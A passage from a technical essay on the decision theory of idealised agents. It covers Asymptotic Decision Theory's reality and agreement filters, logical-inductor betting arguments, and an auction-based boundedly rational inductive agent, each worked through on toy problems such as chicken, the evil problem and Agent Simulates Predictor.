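An agent that always takes option 1 gets a reward of ¾. Option 2 would have given 1, so the agent's regret is ¼. An agent that always takes option 2 gets only ¼, but its regret is zero because option 1 would have given no more. In general the regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret has to choose the policy with the lowest reward. If the two options always gave the same reward, ¼ + p/2, every agent would have zero regret, even though always taking option 1 would get three times as much reward as always taking option 2.

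Regret bounds for optimistic agents are therefore less reassuring when the environment responds to what the agent is likely to do. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent could have had the payoff it missed by choosing differently, but in these problems an agent that chose differently would have faced different payoffs.

### Two good strategies with a bad mixture

The matching game described earlier refutes the 2016 theorem that the strategy step eventually does at least as well as every strategy on its list, and the game involves no opponent that tries to make the agent lose. The evil problem does not refute the theorem, because the predictor would have to compute a limit that may not be computable.

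Against an opponent who chooses from the same distribution, an agent gets 1 by always going left or always going right, but the 2016 agent mixes the two and gets ½.

The faulty step in the proof is the inference that, because these strategies have equal values, the agent's distribution over moves gets arbitrarily close to that of one of them. In the matching game the values are equal, but an even mixture of left and right stays as far from "always left" as it was at the start.

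A rule for breaking ties would solve the matching game. If the agent always went left when the two strategies were equally good, its opponent would go left too, and going left would still be worth 1. Such a rule would fail in the evil problem. If the agent broke ties by taking the shiny box, the inductor would learn to predict this, p would rise above 0.505, and the blank box would look better. The tie exists only as long as the inductor can't predict which box the agent will take.

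### Are these fair tests?

A critic can make any decision theory lose by inventing an opponent who punishes people for using it. Losing to such an opponent is weak evidence of how well the theory guides choices. Testing decision theories by their payoffs therefore requires an account of which problems are fair.

The 2016 standard of fairness requires that agents who act alike get the same result. It rules out this opponent but allows Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor.

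But it also admits the evil problem. Suppose the predictor always forecasts what one particular program would choose, no matter who is choosing. If that program would take the shiny box, anyone who takes the blank box gets $1,000 and anyone who takes the shiny box gets $10. The payoffs depend only on the action. A different program can work out the prediction and get the $1,000, but the predicted program never can. The winning program needn't be any better at reasoning, since a copy of the losing one with a trivial change could win if the change made it choose differently.

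In the comments on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a reader argued that a problem is automatically fair if its payoff is a function of the agent's actions. The author replied that the function can contain a fixed prediction of what this particular agent will do. Learning that the agent takes some action can then lower that action's expected payoff. The post therefore adds the condition that learning which action you take shouldn't be bad news about its results. The reader restated this as requiring the payoff to be uncorrelated with certain facts about what the agent's program does.

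The evil problem fails this condition because the blank box looks worth $505 beforehand but is worth nothing given that the agent takes it. But Newcomb's problem also fails if the model inserts the agent's choice without changing the prediction. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, taking both looks worth $501,000 beforehand but $1,000 given that the agent takes both. Excluding Newcomb's problem for this reason seems too strict, since a theory's answer to it is one of the main things people want to test.

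The 2018 write-up proposes a different definition, "regret-free". Suppose the strategy step optimises for a model m. We can compare what the agent earns in m with what it would have earned there if the strategy step had optimised for another model n, as though the agent were mistaken about which problem it faced. The model m is regret-free if, in the long run, the inductor never expects the agent to do better in m by optimising for any other model.

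In the evil problem, an agent would do better by optimising for a different model. Let n be a model that rewards taking the blank box. An agent that optimised for n would take the blank box every time, which is worth $505 under the model of the evil problem. The agent that optimises for the evil problem itself gets $5.05. So the problem isn't regret-free, and the definition excludes it.

The definition still allows a version in which the predictor forecasts the choice of *whoever* is at the boxes. In that model, the strategy determines both the choice and the prediction, so "always blank" is worth nothing and "always shiny" is worth $10. The agent takes the shiny box and has nothing to regret. No other decision theory can get more than $10, so the agent is no longer at a disadvantage.

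| Problem | Does the same action always bring the same payoff? | Is it regret-free for the 2018 strategy step? |
|---|---|---|
| Evil problem aimed at the strategy step | Yes | No |
| Evil problem aimed at whoever is choosing | Yes | Yes |
| Evil problem aimed at some other theory | Yes | Yes, if the inductor can predict that theory |
| Adversarial Offer aimed at the strategy step | Yes | No |
| Matching game | Yes | Yes |

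The third row shows a weakness that the write-up acknowledges. A problem can be rigged against a rival theory and still count as fair, because fairness depends only on whether ADT's own strategy step has regrets. One could define fairness separately for each agent, but then reasonable problems could count as unfair relative to simple agents. For example, an agent that always takes the option its model ranks lowest would take a $5 bill over a $10 bill. It would have done better if it had believed the $5 bill was worth more, so the problem is "unfair" relative to that agent.

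The last row has a similar difficulty. The matching game is regret-free for the 2018 agent, which picks a single action, but not for the 2016 agent, which mixes its strategies and gets ½. The same game is fair for one agent and unfair for the other because one of them has a defect.

The definition also makes a guarantee too easy to obtain. For any strategy on the list, there is a possible model that rewards following exactly that strategy. So if a problem is regret-free when compared against all such models, the strategy step must do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The 2016 theorem was supposed to prove this, but it is already part of the definition of "fair".

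Some philosophers would reject the comparison of payoffs. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both boxes is rational in a version of Newcomb's problem, although most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all of those who take one box leave with $1,000,000. On this view, doing badly in the evil problem wouldn't show that the agent was irrational. This defence is somewhat convincing when the agent is compared with the rival who collects $1,000, because the predictor singled out the agent and not the rival. It is less convincing for the Adversarial Offer, where the agent could have doubled its payoff by always taking the sure option, and where its own inductor puts its expected payoff at only ¼.

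### How much of the loss comes from optimism

Each of these agents had only one model, so it could not choose a more favourable one. A pessimist with the same model would have lost the same amount. The write-up attributes the failure to treating the environment as a function and plugging actions into it, a problem for every theory that does this, including causal decision theory.

Agents that use conditional values avoid this trap, because the agent gets nothing given that it takes the blank box and $10 given that it takes the shiny one. A learner that averages what it has received from each box also ends up with the shiny box. According to a comment on the tiling post, ordinary reinforcement learning copes with matching pennies too, because the learner comes to believe that its action causes the predictor's response. But, as described earlier, conditional values can be arbitrary for actions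 the agent never takes, and the learner that relies on rare experiments does badly in Agent Simulates Predictor.

Optimism does matter once the agent has a better model available. Suppose its list of models for the evil problem contains a fixed model and a linked model, like the pair in Agent Simulates Predictor. The fixed model is the one used so far. In the linked model, the prediction changes with the strategy, and the best available payoff is $10.

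Both models pass the reality filter, for the same reason as before. If p were predictably above 0.505, the blank box would be worth more than $505 under the fixed model. The agent would act on that model and take the blank box, which contradicts a high p. If p were predictably below 0.505, the agent would take the shiny box for the same reason. So p stays at 0.505 and the agent averages $5.05, although it would have got $10 with the linked model alone. The same reasoning gives ¼ in the Adversarial Offer, where the agent would have got ½ with the linked model alone.

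A pessimist that acts on the surviving model with the lowest promised payoff could settle on the linked model in both problems and get the full $10 or ½. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, it could be stuck with $1,000 while an optimist earned about $999,000. The linked model has the higher promised payoff there because the agent gains when the predictor expects it to take action 1. In the evil problem, the linked model has the lower promised payoff because the predictor uses its forecast to keep the money away from the agent. The agent therefore can't tell which of the two models to act on from the size of the promised payoff.

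The agent's own results would be more informative. In the evil problem, whenever it takes a box that the fixed model values at $505, it gets either $10 or nothing. The reality filter does not account for this shortfall, just as it does not with Delusion in chicken.

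## Stricter tests before a model's promise is trusted

The reality filter never compares a model's promise with what the agent gets by relying on it. Demski and Alex Appel, who wrote the two 2018 posts on ADT, proposed stricter filters. The strictest has a proof that the agent does well in the long run, and it solves the game of chicken, but it can also undo ADT's success in Agent Simulates Predictor.

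### Testing the strategy the agent will follow

A comment on *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* turns Demski's proposal, to test each model on the strategy the agent ends up following, into a condition. In the notation used for ADT above, it is

E[m(best(m))] ≈ E[m(ADT)] ≈ E[U].

The second half is the existing reality filter. The first half is new and requires a model's promise to match its prediction for the agent. The commenter thought this condition was necessary for any reasonable counterfactuals, but wasn't sure it was sufficient.

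This test rejects Spoofer, as Demski intended. But an agent that applies it to every model on every round can never improve. In the case of the agent stuck on the $5 bill, model A promises $10 and the agent gets $5, so A fails. Model B promises $5 and passes, so the agent keeps taking the $5.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent keeps taking whichever action it starts with, so the result depends on how it starts. If it always takes action 2, it gets $1,000. The fixed model's promise is exactly $1,000, so that model passes, while the linked model's promise is $1,000,000, so it fails. If the agent always takes action 1, the linked model's promise is correct and the fixed model fails by $1,000.

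A more sensible test would check a model's promise only on the rounds when the agent acts on that model. This requires conditional expectations, which are unreliable for models the agent rarely uses.

### How a trader can keep an option from being tried

Suppose an agent has two models, and acting on model m would bring it 0.9 while acting on the other would bring 0.5. A wealthy trader sells contracts on the agent's payoff that apply only if the agent acts on m, and keeps selling until their price falls to 0.1. If the agent chooses by comparing conditional values, it then acts on the other model and the contracts are void, as in Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem.

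*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* calls this the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposal to let conditional prediction markets choose government policies. The trader needs enough money to hold the price down, but doesn't need to know anything about m.

Appel's solution is to multiply the error in a conditional expectation by the probability of the condition. A logical inductor's estimate of what happens if the agent acts on m can be badly wrong only when the inductor gives that event a very low probability. The product is then small even if the error is large, so a bad estimate can't get a model rejected while the agent almost never uses it.

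### Checking the predictions for each choice

Appel first used this weighting in a comment on *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. Write P(n) for the inductor's probability that the agent will act on model n, and "| n" for "given that it does". A model m passes the conditional filter if

Σₙ P(n) × |E[m(ADT) | n] − E[U | n]| < δ.

The old filter checks only the overall average, so errors can cancel. Suppose a candidate model's prediction is 0.2 too high when the agent acts on model A and 0.2 too low when it acts on model B, and the agent acts on each half the time. The old filter measures no error, but the conditional filter measures 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The predictions of models that pass the conditional filter have to agree on what the agent gets when it acts on any model it is reasonably likely to use.

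The conditional filter still isn't enough for the game of chicken. Delusion correctly returns 0 for the agent on the rounds when the agent acts on it. It is wrong about the strategy it recommends, which the filter doesn't test.

### Requiring the promise to come true

Appel's October 2018 post adds a filter for this. It requires a model's plug-in value to equal its conditional value, again with a weight:

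P(m) × |E[m(best(m))] − E[m(ADT) | m]| < δ.

The first expectation is the model's promise. The second is what the model predicts for the agent, given that the agent acts on that model. The post calls the requirement that the two agree the CDT=EDT filter, because causal decision theory inserts an action into a model and evidential decision theory conditions on the agent taking it. "Agreement filter" is a more convenient name here.

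The agreement filter also lets the agent escape the wealthy trader. (This calculation and the ones for chicken and Agent Simulates Predictor below are original.) Model m's promised value is 0.9, and the trader holds its conditional value at 0.1, so the gap is 0.8. With δ = 0.01, m passes as long as P(m) is below 0.0125. Whenever m passes, the agent acts on it, because 0.9 is higher than the other model's 0.5. By the usual calibration argument, the agent therefore acts on m in about one round in 80. In those rounds the trader must pay 0.9 on contracts it sold for 0.1.

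The trader loses an average of 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.01 per contract per round, the same as the tolerance. If the tolerances shrink slowly, these losses eventually use up the trader's money. If the tolerances shrink as fast as 1/t², the losses add up to a finite amount that a rich enough trader could afford, which is another reason to tighten the test slowly.

### The filter in the game of chicken

In the mixed case with Copy and Delusion, the agent used Delusion 10% of the time. Delusion's promised value was 0.81, but its conditional value was 0, so the agreement filter gives it a score of 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Delusion fails if the tolerance is below 0.081. Copy passes because both of its values are 0.81.

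The agent still uses Delusion some of the time. If it does so with probability r, the other driver swerves with probability 0.9(1 − r), which is Delusion's promise for going straight. This promise is above 0.81 when r is small, so the agent acts on Delusion whenever Delusion passes the filter. The agent settles at a value of r where r × 0.9(1 − r) = δ.

| Tolerance | Rounds using Delusion | Average payoff |
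|---|---|---|
| No agreement filter | 10% | 0.729 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.801 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.809 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0% | Approaching 0.81 |

The filter also handles the commenter's version of Spoofer, which has a promised value of 1 but a conditional value of 0. The agent can act on it in at most about a fraction δ of rounds. The filter works without excluding discontinuous models beforehand.

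In the evil problem and the Adversarial Offer, the filter helps for the same reason, provided the linked model is on the list. The fixed model predicts about $1,000 for the blank box when the agent usually takes the shiny one, but taking it brings nothing. The agent ends up with nearly $10 per round. An agent with only the fixed model gains nothing from the filter, because it has no better model to switch to.

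### A guarantee with four conditions

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves that an agent using both new filters has sublinear regret relative to the best strategy of the true model. Written out, with m* for the true model, its average shortfall over T rounds,

(1/T) Σ (m*ₜ(best(m*)) − Uₜ),

goes to zero or below. The agent has a finite list of models, and there are four conditions:

1. The inductor learns the agent's payoffs, in the sense that the average difference between Eₜ[Uₜ] and Uₜ goes to zero.
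2. The inductor learns what the true model returns for its own best strategy, in the same sense.
3. The true model passes the conditional filter in the long run.
4. The true model passes the agreement filter in the long run.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the true model's promise exceeds the agent's expected payoff by at least some ε, infinitely often. Because the agent acts on exactly one model per round, its expected payoff is the average of E[U | n] over the models n, weighted by P(n). Models with a tiny P(n) hardly affect this average.

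A model that clearly fails a filter cannot stay likely to be chosen. It scores zero, so it loses to the true model, which passes. If the failing model still seemed a likely choice, a trader could bet against the agent choosing it and make money every time, which no trader can do forever against a logical inductor. The exception is when the true model's promise is also close to zero, but then the agent has almost nothing to lose.

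That leaves rounds on which every likely model passes. For each of these models n,

E[U | n] ≈ E[n(ADT) | n] ≈ E[n(best(n))] ≥ E[m*(best(m*))], approximately.

The first step uses the conditional filter, and the second uses the agreement filter. The last step holds because the agent picks the model with the highest promise. So every likely choice yields at least the true model's promise, and so does the average over those choices, which contradicts the assumption.

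As in the bandit argument, an optimist's regret can't exceed its overestimation, and the two filters force the overestimation to zero. In the mixed case of chicken, Delusion's score of 0.081 exactly equalled the agent's loss per round.

The proof uses only part of the conditional filter, and Appel points out that a single test would be enough:

P(m) × |E[m(best(m))] − E[U | m]| < δ.

This is close to what Demski asked for in 2017, but multiplied by a weight. Appel still prefers the full conditional filter because the single test does not account for a model's mistakes about what happens when the agent acts on *other* models.

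The theorem's value depends on how often its conditions hold. Condition 3 holds if the agent's payoffs come from running the true model on the agent with fresh random bits each round. Condition 1 is plausible because the inductor receives feedback on the payoff every round, but Appel could derive it only by also giving each trader information about the most it could lose. Condition 2 can fail when evidence about the best strategy is sparse and that strategy's payoffs come in clusters.

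Condition 4 excludes even some models that describe the agent's payoffs perfectly, such as Delusion. Appel defends the condition by arguing that in the known toy examples where an accurate model fails, another equally accurate model seems to pass, one in which the agent's choice influences its opponent. Copy is such a model in chicken. This is encouraging, but it has been observed in only a few examples, and someone still has to put the second model on the list.

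### Adding models over time

A designer would like the agent to start with a few models and keep adding more, so that it eventually considers every reasonable one. Appel lists four obstacles to extending the proof.

The step that splits the expected payoff by model relies on a theorem about bundles of shares with a bounded total size, but the bundle grows with the list of models. As the list grows, the trader who bets against failing models also has less profit available per round. The trader's total profit may then stay finite, and a logical inductor can sustain finite losses. Appel suspects that one could solve this second problem by proving that the combined probability of all the failing models goes to zero.

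The tolerances cause more difficulty. The proof adds up one small error per model, so the total stays negligible only if the tolerance shrinks faster than the list grows. If the agent adds one model per round, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/t. But if it shrinks too fast, the true model can't pass the test.

Appel considers the largest obstacle to be whether the true model can pass. For a finite list, its score on the reality filter goes to zero, but the proof doesn't establish a particular rate, and convergence could even be uncomputably slow. Nobody knows how slowly the tolerances have to shrink, or therefore how slowly the list has to grow.

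### What the filter costs in Agent Simulates Predictor

Demski suspected that a stricter reality check might just turn ADT into something like logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), the exploring agent that gets about $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor.

We can test this suspicion on the earlier agent with the linked and fixed models, where q, the predictor's probability of action 1, settled at 0.999.

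At that point both models predict $1,000,000. Acting on the fixed model yields that amount, so its gap is zero. Acting on the linked model yields $1,000 less, and multiplying this shortfall by the probability of acting on that model gives a gap of $999.

ADT measures payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $1,001,000 here, so the linked model's gap is about 0.001. Once the tolerance falls below this, the filter rejects the linked model and keeps the fixed one. The agent then takes action 2, which lowers q and makes the linked model's promise even less accurate. At q = 0.5 its weighted gap is $250,000. The linked model can pass the filter again only when the agent almost never acts on it, so the agent ends up taking action 1 in about a fraction δ of rounds. With δ = 0.0001, it averages about $1,100, no more than the exploring agent did.

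So with these two models, Demski was right. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the linked model doesn't meet condition 4. The fixed model meets all four conditions, and the agent does as well as that model's best strategy, given the forecasts it faces. That standard can be low. As Demski points out in a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, the best strategy under the true model is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the agent's exploration.

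The calculation doesn't show that every stricter test fails on Agent Simulates Predictor. If the linked model is the only one on the list, the agent always takes action 1, q goes to 1, and the promise comes true.

The result also depends on the predictor. Suppose it foresees the agent's actual choice on every round, instead of making a forecast that the agent can work out in advance. Acting on the linked model then earns the agent the full $1,000,000, so that model passes. Acting on the fixed model earns only $1,000, far less than the promise, so the filter limits the fixed model to about a fraction δ of rounds.

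| What the predictor does | Average without the agreement filter | Average with it, as the tolerance shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a forecast the agent can work out in advance | $999,001 | $1,000 |
| Foresees each round's choice | $999,001 | $1,000,000 |

If the bonus in the second row were $500,000, the filter would raise the average from $750,000 to nearly $1,000,000. The filter favours models in which today's choice is evidence about today's payoff. If the agent already knows the forecast, its choice provides no evidence about it, and the filter favours the model in which the forecast is fixed.

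### Betting against an agent whose expectations disagree

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, abramdemski (2018) gives a more general argument for requiring plug-in and conditional values to agree. Demski proposes that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactual expectations systematically. In the example, an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move before playing. If the agent compared plug-in values and could also decline to play and receive ¼, it would keep playing because it wrongly expects ½.

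Sam Eisenstat tends to call such environments unfair. abramdemski instead blames the counterfactuals, because an agent whose opponent can see its move gets 0 however it plays. On this view, the agreement filter is a requirement on the agent, not a way to exclude hard problems.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* goes further by showing how a bookmaker could take money from an agent whose expectations disagree. In its example, Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or run, and Death is waiting wherever it predicted the agent would be. The agent's plug-in values give it a 50% chance of escaping whether it stays or runs.

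As part of the same decision, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values this at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Once it has acted, it expects to die for certain. The bookmaker now offers it 0.5 in return for agreeing to pay 3 if it survives, and the agent accepts because it expects never to have to pay. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5 whatever happens.

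For a given disagreement, the amount the bookmaker can take from an agent is proportional to the probability that the agent chooses the action in question. The agreement filter multiplies the disagreement by a similar probability, so a model with a large disagreement can pass only if the agent rarely acts on it, in which case the bookmaker has little to gain.

Appel objected that adding bets can change the decision. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray hitting the agent's circuits subtracts another 1,000. If the agent goes right only when a ray has hit it, the conditional value of going right is −1,010. A bookmaker who wants to exploit the gap between −10 and −1,010 has to persuade the agent to go right. A bet that costs 1 and pays 12 for going right without a ray would make going right the best option, but going right would then no longer be evidence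 of a cosmic ray, so the gap would disappear.

Demski replied with bets too small to affect the choice. Suppose a ray hits the agent once in a million decisions. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if a ray has hit it and it goes right. The ticket is worth about two millionths. While deciding, the agent accepts a tenth of a millionth to cancel the ticket, because it is now considering going left, in which case the ticket would pay nothing. Overall, it loses nine tenths of a millionth. This answers the objection if one accepts that any certain loss, however small, is a sign of irrationality. Demski was not sure how much weight such arguments deserve.

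Larger losses are possible. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in every box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer can take at most one box. Since she can't have predicted that he would buy both, a causal reasoner must think that at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. But any box he buys contains money only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average.

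They turn this into a certain loss by letting the buyer pay $0.20 the day before to avoid the offer. A causal reasoner knows he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A defender of causal decision theory might say that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. He would have to be completely unpredictable, because a seller who is right 51% of the time can still profit by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. Choosing by coin toss would help, unless the seller can see that he is using a coin and empties the boxes in response.

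A better reply is that the buyer could avoid the loss without making his expectations agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a buyer who considers several probability distributions and judges each box by the worst of them. He would buy neither box, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So their example shows that something is wrong with orthodox causal decision theory, but not that making expectations agree is the only way to fix it.

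### Agreement without deriving one value from the other

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues against dropping plug-in values in favour of conditional ones, though this might seem simpler if the two expectations should agree. The argument uses a problem called Troll Bridge, in which crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

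Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. An agent that respects its conditional values would then cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove it, and it never crosses, even though it could have done so safely.

Demski's solution is to keep the agent's counterfactual value for crossing at 10 even on the assumption that crossing is provably bad. The agent would then cross for a good reason, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the proof would fail. Without that proof, the conditional value can also be 10. The two values agree in reality, though they can differ within a hypothetical argument. The agreement filter works similarly, since the agent chooses by plug-in values and uses conditional values only as a check.

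Demski presents this as a research programme and has not built an agent that carries it out. One difficulty is that wrong counterfactuals may never lose money in the inductor's market. In a small Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box can hold $10. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, takes one, and gets $10. A trader who thinks the prediction is fixed says that taking both would have brought $11, while a trader who thinks the prediction is linked to the choice says $1. Neither claim can be checked, because the agent didn't take both boxes, so the price can stay at $11 and the second trader loses the bet. If the bets were conditional on taking both boxes, the market would refund this one, and the second trader could profit on occasions when the agent did take both.

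The requirement also doesn't apply to actions the agent never takes, which abramdemski calls a major caveat. In the blackmail problem, an agent that pays after receiving the letter correctly expects no scandal, and an agent that refuses correctly expects one whenever the letter arrives. Since both agents' expectations are correct for the action they take, the requirement doesn't tell us which action is better.

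### What is left for optimism to do

Once every likely model has passed both filters, each model's promise equals what the agent gets by acting on it. Picking the one with the highest promise is then the same as picking the highest conditional payoff, which an agent could do without any principle of optimism.

Demski makes a stronger version of this point in the comments on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*. The inductor's own conditional expectations could serve as a model, and that model would always pass the test. Any other model that passes can disagree with it only about actions the other model doesn't recommend, so the other model can't predict a higher payoff. Demski knew of no example where the filtered version of ADT did better than LIDT.

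That reasoning covers only actions with a reasonable chance of being taken. In the five-and-ten problem with a rich trader, the $10 bill's conditional value and the probability that the agent takes it are both near zero. The model that values the bill at $10 passes because its weight is tiny, and its promise is the highest, so the agent tries the bill. An agent that relied only on conditional values would need a separate rule for exploration. Epsilon-exploration would also make it try actions that are disastrous under every model, whereas the optimist tries only actions that rank first under some model on its list.

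Optimism is therefore reduced to a rule for deciding which neglected options to try, and the new filters don't make trying them any safer. In the earlier choice between staying put and a jump that ends all reward, the optimistic model has almost no weight before the first jump, so it passes the filters and the agent jumps. Demski's original condition, applied to every model on every round, would have rejected this model because it predicts more reward than the agent is getting, but it would also have rejected the model if the prediction had been true.

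## Trusting only hypotheses that keep their promises

The agreement filter relies on a logical inductor's expectations about what happens when the agent acts on a model, and those expectations are least reliable for models the agent rarely uses. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality relies instead on a record of the rewards the agent actually received. If a proposal keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to try it, and may keep rejecting it only if trying it keeps bringing less than promised. The theory is still partly optimistic, because the agent follows the highest promise it has no reason to distrust.

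### Estimates, promises and records

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a payoff Uₜ between 0 and 1. It also announces an *estimate* eₜ of that payoff in advance. A *hypothesis* h likewise recommends an option each round and promises a payoff hₜ. It specifies much less than a counterfactual model, which must give a payoff for every strategy. The theory leaves the payoffs of untaken options undefined.

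The agent has to meet two requirements. The first is *no overestimation*: its average overestimation over T rounds,

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − Uₜ),

must go to zero or below as T grows. An agent could manage this by always estimating 0, whatever it chose. The second requirement, *coverage*, prevents that by tying the estimates to the hypotheses. It uses three definitions:

- The agent *rejects* h in any round where hₜ > eₜ.
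- A *test set* M for h is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that h recommended.
- The *record* of h after T rounds is Σ (Uₜ − hₜ), added up over the rounds in M so far.

The agent covers a hypothesis h if it rejects h only finitely many times, or if h's record, measured only in the rounds when the agent rejects h, falls without limit. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and yields 0.6 each time has a record of −3 after ten tests. The agent can keep rejecting it only if it also keeps testing it. The agent never has to test a hypothesis that promises less than the agent already expects.

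Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. The requirements are much stronger together. If a hypothesis always delivers exactly what it promises, its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least as high as the promise. Because the agent doesn't overestimate on average, it must earn at least that much on average.

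### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a sure payoff xₜ or bet on the binary digit of π in position 2ᵗ. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, which soon becomes impossible. If nobody can predict such digits quickly, the sensible policy is to bet when xₜ is below ½ and take the sure payoff when it is above.

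Two kinds of hypothesis are enough to make a BRIA do this. The first always recommends the sure payoff and promises xₜ. Its record is always zero, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. This requirement alone would allow the agent to take the sure payoff every time.

The other kind always recommends the bet and promises ½ − ε, for some small ε. If the choice of test rounds has nothing to do with the digits, the bet pays ½ on average, so the record rises by about ε per test and goes to infinity. The agent's estimate must therefore get up to ½ − ε as well, for every ε on the list, however small. (A promise of exactly ½ would be less useful, because a long run of bad luck could push its record very low.)

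In the limit, the agent must estimate at least the larger of xₜ and ½, and must earn that much on average. If the sure payoff xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent has to average 0.6. Always betting would earn 0.5 on average, and so would always taking the sure payoff. The agent can average 0.6 only if it bets in nearly all the rounds where the sure payoff is 0.3 and takes the sure payoff in nearly all the others.

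### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The same reasoning solves the Adversarial Offer. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises ½. Because it always keeps this promise, the agent must eventually estimate at least ½ and earn at least ½ on average. The risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option must approach 100%.

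A rival hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises a reward of 1. Every test lowers its record by 1, so the agent may reject it forever. The risky option would have yielded 1 in every round when the agent took the sure one, but no hypothesis's record includes those rewards. An agent that compares plug-in values does use them, and so averages only ¼.

### Why a hypothesis has to name a figure

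In a simpler theory without promises, the agent would try various policies and follow the one with the highest average payoff so far. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why this fails with a problem in which the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its payoff.

Suppose the list is {0.2, 0.4} in even rounds and {0.6, 0.9} in odd rounds. One policy takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above ½, or the largest if none is above ½. If the agent tests the first policy only in even rounds and the second only in odd rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The agent would conclude that taking the largest number is the worse policy, even though that policy would have yielded 0.9 in the odd rounds.

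Promises remove the problem because they adjust to the round. A hypothesis that takes the largest number can promise 0.4 in even rounds and 0.9 in odd ones. Its record is zero wherever the agent tests it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Random testing would also work, but only if the environment can't predict the randomness.

### An auction with play money

The paper shows that BRIAs exist by constructing one, using an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with no money. In every round:

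1. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, and announces the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives an amount equal to the agent's payoff.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. For hypothesis number i in round t, this can be 1/(t × i²).

Each hypothesis must receive allowances that add up to an unlimited total over time, so that it always gets another chance. But the average amount handed out per round must go to zero.

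To see why the agent covers every hypothesis, suppose that it rejects one. The hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have had too little money to bid its full promise, which means it had less than 1 left. But the total of its allowances so far grows without limit, so it must have lost almost all of that money in rounds it won, which are its tests. Its record has fallen by at least as much as it lost. The agent also can't reject the hypothesis forever without testing it, because the hypothesis's savings would eventually pass 1 and it could then bid its full promise.

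The agent doesn't overestimate, because no hypothesis can go into debt. Winners can overpay by at most the allowances they received, which total about 24 over the first million rounds, so the average overestimation over those rounds is at most about 0.000024.

The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function g(t), the agent's running time is g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasts the auction, which only has to find the largest number in a list, with the published algorithm for logical inductors, which has to search for prices that balance the orders of all the traders.

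The agent needs the extra time if it has to cover every hypothesis that runs within the limit. If the agent itself ran within the limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test that hypothesis.

### A promised win in chicken

Unlike ADT's filter, the auction compares the actual payoff with the promised one, and only in rounds when the agent acts on the promise. An original calculation shows how much difference this makes.

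Two identical drivers run the same auction with two hypotheses. Safe recommends swerving and promises 0.8, while Win recommends going straight and promises 1. Every bid in the opening round is zero, so Safe wins because it is first on the list. After that it always has enough to bid 0.8, and it gets 0.8 back.

Win saves its allowance until round 15, when it has more than 0.8. Because the drivers are identical, it then outbids Safe in both cars at once, and they crash. Win loses everything and starts saving again. It next outbids Safe in round 357, then around rounds 8,700 and 215,000. The drivers crash four times in the first million rounds and get 0.8 in each of the others. Two ADT drivers with the commenter's Spoofer on their list crash every time.

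Unlike ADT's filter, the auction also carries past losses forward, because a hypothesis that has lost its money cannot win again until it receives new allowances.

A rich hypothesis also cannot cheaply keep the others from being tried, the way the rich trader does with void bets in Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem. In the auction, a rich hypothesis that recommends the $5 bill can shut out one that accurately promises $10 only by bidding at least $10. It then loses $5 every round until its money runs out.

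### The endless series of hopeful hypotheses

The auction also limits the harm from the button that always gives shocks. On the auction's scale, let a shock be worth 0, leaving the button alone ½, and the hoped-for reward 1. The first hypothesis on the list recommends leaving the button alone and promises ½. Each of the others waits for a certain number of shocks, then recommends pressing and promises 1.

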